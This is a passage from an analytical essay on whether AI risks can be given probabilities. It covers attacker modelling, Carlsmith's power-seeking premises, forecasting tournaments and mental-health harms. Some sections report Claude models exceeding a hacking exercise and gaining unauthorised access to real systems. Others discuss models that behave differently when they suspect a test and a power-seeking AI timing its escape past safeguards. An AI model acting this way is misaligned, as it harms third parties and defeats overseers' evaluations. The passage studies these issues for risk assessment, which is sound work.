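An attacker, unlike a pump, might behave differently because of a risk assessment. In 2008 the US National Research Council made this a central criticism of a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security. The department had put terrorists' choices into an event tree and asked experts for the probability of each, much as a nuclear analyst would for a valve. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, called for models that treat terrorists as intelligent opponents who watch the defences and plan accordingly.

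How much risk a defence removes can depend heavily on whether attackers change methods. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year, 80 by one method and 20 by another, and both methods succeed 10% of the time, so ten attacks succeed. A new defence then cuts the first method's success rate to 1%. If the criminals don't change methods, 2.8 attacks a year will succeed, and the defence will have removed 72% of the risk. If they all switch to the second method, ten will still succeed.

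A model can also underestimate the risk if it ignores how difficulty affects the number of attempts. Few people try an attack that looks too difficult, but more may try if AI makes it easier. Righetti tested this by changing two inputs for science and engineering graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to about 10% alone left median deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one in a million alone left them below 33,000. Doing both raised them above 100,000. The GovAI model includes some of this effect by doubling willingness to try, but Righetti chose the factor of two by judgement. A better model would link the two inputs directly.

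SaferAI's models leave out defenders' responses. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a poor basis for a longer forecast. Criminals' methods also change quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it.

Analysts have a partial answer for common crimes. If there are thousands of attacks a year, they can remeasure the success rate every few months and see when criminals change tactics, much as insurers revise their prices after each year's claims. For epidemics there are no yearly counts to learn from, so an error about attackers' behaviour could last for decades. Nuclear regulators avoid the problem by requiring plants to withstand a specified attacker, the design basis threat, regardless of how likely such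 an attack is.

### Missing checks, linked steps and unlisted scenarios

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, treats validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to test overall risk estimates against, participants suggested checking individual parts of a model instead. For example, a controlled trial can measure how much AI helps novice hackers with a task, and analysts can compare the result with the experts' guess. This could considerably improve the estimate for one step, but it would not show whether the modellers had chosen the right steps.

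The usual assumption that the inputs are independent is also hard to replace, because experts can hardly estimate every possible link between pairs of inputs. A model with five inputs has ten pairs, and a model with ten inputs, such as SaferAI's ransomware model, has 45.

Ignoring links between the inputs' errors can make the final range much too narrow. Suppose three inputs are multiplied together, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 54. If all three are wrong for the same reason, such as a general underestimate of AI, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

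Both models partly address this. Righetti raised the chance of overcoming practical obstacles because people who had succeeded in the laboratory would be unusually capable. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each step given success in the one before. Each run of their simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals, as should happen. But sampling this way does not correct a mistake that all the experts share.

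The list of scenarios will also be incomplete. Righetti leaves out larger groups, governments and diseases that do not spread between people, and suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. Nine cyberattack models likewise cover only part of cybercrime. An entirely new kind of attack is an even bigger problem, because the method multiplies the baseline number of attackers and attempts by the uplift. That baseline is zero for a new attack, so the estimated risk is zero however large the uplift.

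Jackson and colleagues conclude that an incomplete model may be adequate for one purpose but not another. A lower bound on risk can show that a danger deserves attention or help compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release, because the missing scenarios might contain most of the risk.

### What explicit numbers are good for

Modellers reply that without numbers, experts may not notice that they disagree. Two experts may agree that AI creates a "significant" risk while one means a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 50. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numbers make mistakes easier to notice. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime damage and yearly losses do not change, somebody can look for the error.

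The biological estimates support the claim about disagreement. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people capable of making a virus, about 100 for the yearly risk of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for deaths. Much of the dispute was about motives and whether a suitable virus already exists, and better tests of AI would not settle either question. A laboratory trial could narrow the range for how many people AI would enable to make a virus, and a funder can now see that an experiment would help there.

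A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guessed that it would be better to ask experts directly about the final outcome. The reviewers of the GovAI model estimated both the formula's inputs and the final outcome. As a group, their direct estimates were close to the formula's results, which suggests that the formula represented their views reasonably well, although they had seen its result for each scenario just before giving their final answer.

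A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to make a decision. Righetti puts the harm added by AI in the first scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Under some company safety rules, harm counts as severe from around the central figure, so the classification could differ between the two ends of the range. But a safeguard that costs less than $1 billion a year and prevents a tenth of the harm would be worth buying even at the bottom of the range. The Reactor Safety Study's error bounds were much too narrow, and these may be as well. If the true harm were $1 billion a year, the same safeguard would be worth at most $100 million a year.

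## Can loss of human control over AI be given a probability?

The attack models start with a person who decides to do harm. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the extreme case, in which AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity.

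Loss of human control over AI would be a discrete harm. If it happened suddenly, people would easily agree that it had happened, and it needs no baseline because it cannot happen without AI. The other conditions for probabilistic risk assessment are harder to meet. There is only one world to observe, and nobody can count the occasions on which an AI system could have taken control of it. The systems also change every few months. Deaths are not quite the right unit of harm, because people could lose power permanently and stay alive.

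The Reactor Safety Study also dealt with an accident that had not yet happened, but its analysts could start from records of smaller failures. Jackson and colleagues note that this kind of analysis assumes people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Researchers have written increasingly detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe but have few methods for assigning them probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

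Carlsmith also points out that an AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. This changes the chance of getting past safeguards. Suppose that two safeguards are both out of action at the same time for one moment in every 10,000. A random fault would have a one in 10,000 chance of getting past them, but a system that could recognise those moments and wait for one would nearly always get past.

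### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability. The table also shows how the overall estimate changes if the first five probabilities are all 10 percentage points lower or higher.

| Premise | 10 points lower | Carlsmith, 2021 | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
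| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
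| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The result destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 1.8% | 5.1% | 12.0% |

Each percentage assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them is valid even if the premises are not independent. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Few people could say whether their confidence in the third premise is 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size across the table change the answer almost sevenfold. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

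In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not give new figures for the premises, but the last column shows that small changes to them could have produced this increase.

Some of the premises will be settled sooner than others. A reader who thinks that the systems in the first premise already exist can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Treating the incentives as certain too raises it to 9.9%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the third, fourth and fifth premises, which together reduce the total by a factor of nearly ten. These premises are about whether such systems would seek power and whether people would stop them in time, and there is much less evidence on both questions.

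Carlsmith's estimate formally comes from a model, but the inputs are one person's judgements, so in practice it is close to a bare judgement. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and says he gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" would be less informative.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

A common objection to this method is that almost anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. If a conclusion depends on ten steps that each deserve 99%, its probability is about 90%. A cautious analyst who gives each step 90% will get about 35%.

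People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. The fifth premise is about a world in which AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, safety work has failed, and governments have not responded well enough to earlier warnings. Someone living in that world would probably be more worried than we are when we imagine it. An analyst who doesn't adjust for this will set the fifth probability too low.

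Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, calls his total a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

But a chain with fewer steps can make it easier to overlook how many things have to go wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably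 made the outcome easier to imagine.

Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This only weakly supports the original figure, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions. A better check would be to give the long and short versions to separate groups of people who had seen neither.

### Specialists and superforecasters

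The best-known attempt to collect many people's estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, made forecasts, argued about them for months and revised them. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. These estimates cover every way AI might cause such deaths, including deliberate misuse, and not only loss of control.

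The arguments did little to bring the two groups together. The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for nearer-term events that would change their minds, but even the best of these would be expected to close only a small part of the gap.

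By 2025 the institute could score the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached it that July. This is weak evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, which may have rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. It is weak because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the scored questions, and people with better short-term scores did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

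### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability.

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar past cases to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that other species' extinctions or past technologies are similar enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observations, but there is no comparable theory of how AI systems would overpower people. This leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust if the person has a good record. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt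 that skill at predicting ordinary events carries over to very rare ones.

The Brier score, the usual scoring rule for forecasts, illustrates their last point. It squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. Suppose two people answer 38 questions identically, except that one gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and the other gives it 0.1%. If the catastrophe does not happen, the first person's penalty on that question is 0.01 and the second person's is practically zero. By comparison, someone who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance gets a penalty of about 0.95 on that question. A hundredfold disagreement about the catastrophe therefore has almost no effect on who looks like the better forecaster.

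Waiting will not help us much in choosing between estimates either. If Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% and the top of his range, 40%, seem equally plausible now, reaching 2070 without a catastrophe should raise our confidence in the 5% estimate from 50% to only 61%.

Carlsmith had already answered part of this. He sympathises with people who doubt predictions about events decades away, but says that anyone who tries to influence the future is in effect betting on it, whether or not they state a forecast. This is the same Bayesian argument as the one about the costly safeguard, and it also doesn't show that any particular estimate is good.

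A stronger reply is that many decisions do not depend on the exact number. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. It would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points if the worried group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is right, and by 0.012 points if the sceptics are. Even the smaller reduction, about one chance in 8,000 of saving civilisation, may justify an inexpensive measure such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents. But the two groups could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about a very expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development, and a government cannot tell from the estimates which group to believe.

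Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore most persuasive for expensive policies. They still favour government measures that make sense under a wide range of estimates, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as what AI will be able to do, are more achievable. The tournament's results on the Olympiad suggest that these forecasts are difficult too, but people can find out within a few years whether they were wrong.

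### Counting smaller incidents

Smaller failures of control do happen, and people can count them. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

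Anthropic found other incidents when it searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts of hacking tests. In three cases, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth case was in transcripts missing from that search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

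The rates of about one in five (9 of 43) and one in 120 million (4 of 481 million) differ by a factor of 25 million, largely because they have different denominators. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. The useful denominator would be the number of times a model could have broken into something, which a wide search for incidents does not give. The numerator is uncertain too, because Claude, when reviewing another Claude's transcript, may overlook the same wrongdoing that the first one failed to recognise.

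Even with a perfect count of incidents, an analyst would still need the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe to estimate the risk. If there are ten serious incidents a year and one in 1,000 of them would grow into a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1%. If the fraction is one in a million, the yearly risk is 0.001%. Reactor analysts can use an event tree to trace what follows a stuck valve, but for an AI system that has broken into somebody's server, the later branches depend on what the system would do next and how people would respond.

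### Models that suspect a test

By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 tests without a failure put a model's failure rate below three in 10,000, provided the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

There is now good reason to doubt that assumption, because a model may realise that it is being tested. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, warned in March that such awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. An alignment assessment checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

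Suppose that a model treats 96% of 10,000 test runs as possible tests and behaves perfectly in them. In the other 400, it does something harmful once in 200 runs on average. Only those 400 runs can reveal the problem, so the testers should expect two failures and would estimate a rate of about one in 5,000. If the model rarely mistook real use for a test, the rate there would be about 25 times higher. There is also a 13% chance that the testers would see no failures. They might then announce an upper bound of three in 10,000, when the rate in real use would be about 50 in 10,000.

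Testers could correct for this by using only the 400 runs in which the model suspected nothing. A clean record in those runs would put the rate below 0.75%, a correct but much weaker bound. However, testers can't be sure which runs to keep, because a model might suspect a test without showing it. The runs that arouse no suspicion may also be the ones with the least at stake.

A model that considers it might be in a test may behave the same way it would otherwise, or it may suspect tests in real use as well and be equally careful there. Suspicion alone therefore does not show that the model is hiding anything. But good behaviour in those runs could mean either that the model would also behave well in real use or that it behaves well only in tests, and more runs of the same kind will not show which.

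A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes its environment is simulated has less reason to hold back. Test results could therefore overstate some failure rates and understate others, and an analyst can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin.

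Training can also make benchmark scores misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether the models were simply trained to do well on them. A model trained that way could score well without being aligned.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Nine harmful runs out of 43 prove that the model can act harmfully under some realistic conditions, while 43 clean runs would have been much weaker evidence that it can't.

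### Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic has to make decisions with this evidence, and it describes the risk mostly in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The report assesses whether misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend, could lead Anthropic's models to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

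The phrases "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied as they stand. One reader might take them to mean a 1% chance that the misalignment exists and a 70% chance that the safeguards would be enough, which gives a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fall short. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%, which gives 5%. The two results differ by a factor of about 17, even though both readers accept the same statements.

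Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" judgement with four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. These are less reassuring together if they are not independent. If models can recognise tests, the good results from earlier and current models may be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes among the limitations of its analysis.

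METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

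That last doubt matters most for estimating a probability, because how much a "low" verdict should reassure us depends on how likely Anthropic's methods were to detect a high risk. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that the risk is high, and the methods always give a "low" verdict when the risk really is low. A "low" verdict then reduces that probability to about 1% if the methods would detect a high risk nine times in ten, but only to about 7% if they would detect it three times in ten.

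Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

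Real use provides evidence that depends less on whether a model can recognise a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, even though Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. It adds that the reviewers would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. By the 3/*n* rule, six weeks without a major incident rule out such incidents happening more often than about once a fortnight. They provide very little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, or about a model that has not yet had an opportunity to cause one.

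Developers also have to redo any argument that rests on limited capabilities for each more capable model. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that help build their successors will suddenly produce much more powerful ones. She considers the companies' present claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would prefer that outside investigators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

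## Can harms that build up gradually across a population be calculated?

AI may do harm through effects too small for anyone to report, as well as through events such as car crashes, attacks and a sudden loss of control. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects can add up to serious damage.

Lists of AI incidents leave out harms that build up gradually across a population. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT warns that the scale rates incidents one at a time, so it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation. The tracker could include a company that dismissed 50 illustrators and blamed AI, but it would miss 5,000 companies that each hired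 one fewer illustrator because of AI. Better reporting would not help, because none of those companies would have an incident to report.

Mental health, public information, and work and skills could all suffer gradually, but the obstacles to calculating the risk differ:

| Condition | Users' mental health | Quality of public information | Loss of work or skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Partly met: doctors can diagnose depression | Fails: no agreed point at which information has become bad | Partly met: we can count dismissals, but not skills that nobody learned |
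| Exposure | Partly met: companies can count users and hours, but nobody knows which matters | Fails: nearly everyone is exposed, including people who never use AI | Partly met: AI also affects workers who do not use it |
| Baseline | Hard to find: people in distress may use chatbots more | Fails: no unexposed group | Hard to find: trade, interest rates and fashion also change jobs |
| Unit | Mostly met: symptom scores, years of healthy life | Fails | Met for lost pay, fails for lost skills |

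The remaining condition, stability, is a problem in all three cases. If ten years of heavy chatbot use damaged people's social skills, the products responsible would probably be gone before anyone had measured the damage.

### The attributable fraction

Public health researchers faced a similar problem with smoking. A doctor cannot usually tell whether smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer, but researchers can estimate how many cancers a whole population would have avoided without it. In 1953 the American epidemiologist Morton Levin published a formula for this share, now called the attributable fraction:

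attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of people exposed, and RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If unexposed people have a risk of *B*, exposure adds *B*(RR − 1) to each exposed person's risk, or *Bp*(RR − 1) on average across the population. The total risk is then *B* + *Bp*(RR − 1). When we divide the added risk by this total, *B* cancels out and leaves the formula.

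Suppose that 20% of people use a product and that it raises their risk of depression by 10%, a relative risk of 1.1. The attributable fraction is 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%. In a country with 5 million cases of depression a year, the product would account for about 98,000 of them. Nobody could identify which ones, because ten out of every eleven users who became depressed would have become depressed without it.

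The formula needs a dose, a comparison group and a causal estimate. The dose defines who counts as exposed. For smoking it is cigarettes per day, but for a chatbot it could be hours of use, years of use or the kind of conversation. The comparison group shows how often unexposed people fall ill. The causal estimate is the hardest to get, because exposed people may differ from unexposed people in other ways.

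For example, suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 are socially isolated. Isolated people have a 30% chance of depression, and everyone else has a 5% chance. Chatbots don't affect anyone's risk of depression, but half of the isolated people use them heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. About 14% of the heavy users will be depressed, compared with 6% of the rest. A researcher who didn't know who was isolated would calculate a relative risk of 2.2 and attribute 14% of all depression to chatbots, when the true figure is zero.

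Researchers can adjust for isolation if they have measured it. They can also randomly assign people to use a product or avoid it, which balances the groups even on things nobody measured. But detecting a small effect requires a very large trial. If 10% of people who avoid the product become depressed in a year, a trial would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.1. Smoking was easier to study because heavy smokers get lung cancer many times as often as non-smokers, a difference too large for most hidden causes to explain.

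### What OpenAI's crisis figures measure

The largest published numbers on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The technology newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
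|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages. By September the number had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the percentages have not changed, about 700,000 people a week now show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning.

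A weekly share is not enough to calculate the yearly one. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share equals the weekly share of 0.15%, but if they are different people each week, it is close to 8%.

OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms, as medical tests for rare diseases do. Suppose that 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, which matches the published figure, but nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be false alarms. If the system instead missed many real cases, the figure would be too low.

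Even perfect detection would show only how many users are in crisis, not how many are in crisis because of ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any product with a billion users will have many who are suffering. Some of them come to a chatbot for that reason. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. If 1.5 million users show signs of suicidal planning and 1.4 million of them would have done so without ChatGPT, the product has made things worse for 100,000 people. OpenAI's figure would still be 1.5 million if the number without ChatGPT would have been 1.6 million, in which case the product has helped 100,000.

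The rate at which the chatbot responds badly to people in crisis is closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of crisis, but does not give their rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who judged sample responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. An analyst would also need to know how often a bad response leads to an injury. Makers of medical devices have to make the same kind of estimate for their products, but nobody has measured this rate for chatbots.

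A lawsuit over one person's harm depends on different evidence from an estimate of harm across a population. OpenAI reports that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. If relative risk were the only evidence, it would have to be above 2 for the product to be more likely than not the cause of a given user's illness. But a transcript can show what the chatbot told a particular person, so a plaintiff could have a strong case even if the average effect on users were tiny.

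### What the trials and cohort studies found

According to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), relatively little research estimates the effect of chatbots on mental health by comparing users with people who abstain. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a four-week trial, published by Fang and colleagues in 2025, in which the people who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot, such as text or voice, and not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

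The best evidence so far is a November 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to a point where 46% of people are less lonely than they are. The two-week group also met more people in person. The trial found no significant effect on mood or on wider psychological well-being.

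Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. If that is how the effect works, warnings about AI "companions" would not cover much of it.

We can put this result into Levin's formula if we assume that 10% of people who do not use AI are severely lonely, that loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and that using AI raises every user's score by 0.10 standard deviations. Nearly 12% of users would then be severely lonely, a relative risk of about 1.19. If 30% of adults use AI as much as the people in the trial, the attributable fraction would be about 5%. In a country of 100 million adults, AI would account for about 560,000 cases of severe loneliness.

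That number is very uncertain. A 95% interval calculated from the trial's result runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, which would put the attributable fraction between 0.6% and 10%. The calculation also assumes that two weeks without AI undo the effects of months or years of use. The group that went without AI for two weeks was still less lonely two weeks after the trial ended, when people could use AI again, so part of the benefit may have come from new habits rather than the absence of AI. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people answer questions about their feelings.

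It is also unclear how to measure the dose. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used it for more hours a day did not. If years of use matter more than hours, daily use is a poor measure of the risk. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, which is reassuring only if long sessions cause the harm. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so their result may not apply to the average teenager.

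*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. There was no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This does not contradict the larger trial, because a simple comparison with 183 people would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the size of the effect in question.

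Cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning them to groups, can cover longer periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so the study can't show which changed first. Someone who had become depressed might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, so we don't know how they were doing.

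Taken at face value, the evidence supports a small effect on loneliness. It is far too limited to support an attributable fraction for depression, let alone for suicide, which is so rare that even a trial with 15,000 people in each group might include only a few cases.

### When AI affects people who do not use it

Levin's formula compares exposed people with unexposed people, so it works only if the exposure doesn't affect the unexposed group. Suppose fabricated news stories reduce trust in the news equally among people who use AI and people who don't. The relative risk would then be 1, and the formula would give an attributable fraction of zero.

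In an essay for a London School of Economics blog, the researcher Jun-E Tan explains why harms of this kind are hard to see. If we draw people as dots and the connections between them as lines, a wrongful arrest harms one dot and a biased hiring system harms many. Damage to public trust harms the lines, including those between people whom AI has not harmed directly, so counting injured people would miss it.

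Researchers could compare whole countries or periods instead of individuals, but there are few countries to compare, and those countries differ in many other ways. Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. The share of online articles written by AI is easy enough to define, but it doesn't measure how many articles are false. Trust in the news is no better a measure, because a fall in trust would be sensible if the news had become less reliable.

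For jobs, comparing individuals can even give the wrong sign. In a hypothetical firm of 100 translators, 20 start using AI and do the work of 60, so the firm dismisses 40 of the other 80. None of the AI users lose their jobs, but half of the non-users do. The formula gives an attributable fraction of minus 25%, which implies that AI saved ten jobs, although it eliminated 40.

Economists avoid this mistake by comparing firms, occupations or regions, and they can measure the harm in lost pay. Lost skills are harder to quantify. A doctor who relies on AI to read scans may become worse at reading them alone, but this doesn't harm patients until the AI fails or is unavailable. The loss of skill is therefore partly a harm in itself and partly a hazard, like an undetected fault in a backup pump.

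### The social cost of carbon

Governments have already put a price on one diffuse harm. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists run a climate model with and without the extra emissions, convert the difference into losses such as deaths and failed crops, and add up the losses over centuries. They do not try to trace a particular flood to that tonne.

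Before adding them up, they reduce the value of later losses with a discount rate, *r*. Damage that happens *t* years from now has a value today of

damage / (1 + r)^t

The choice of rate has an enormous influence on the answer. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published estimates at three rates, using the same climate and damage models for each:

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | EPA's social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
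|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85,000 | $120 |
| 2.0% | $138,000 | $190 |
| 1.5% | $226,000 | $340 |

A common way to choose the rate goes back to Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who proposed measuring beliefs by bets:

r = δ + ηg

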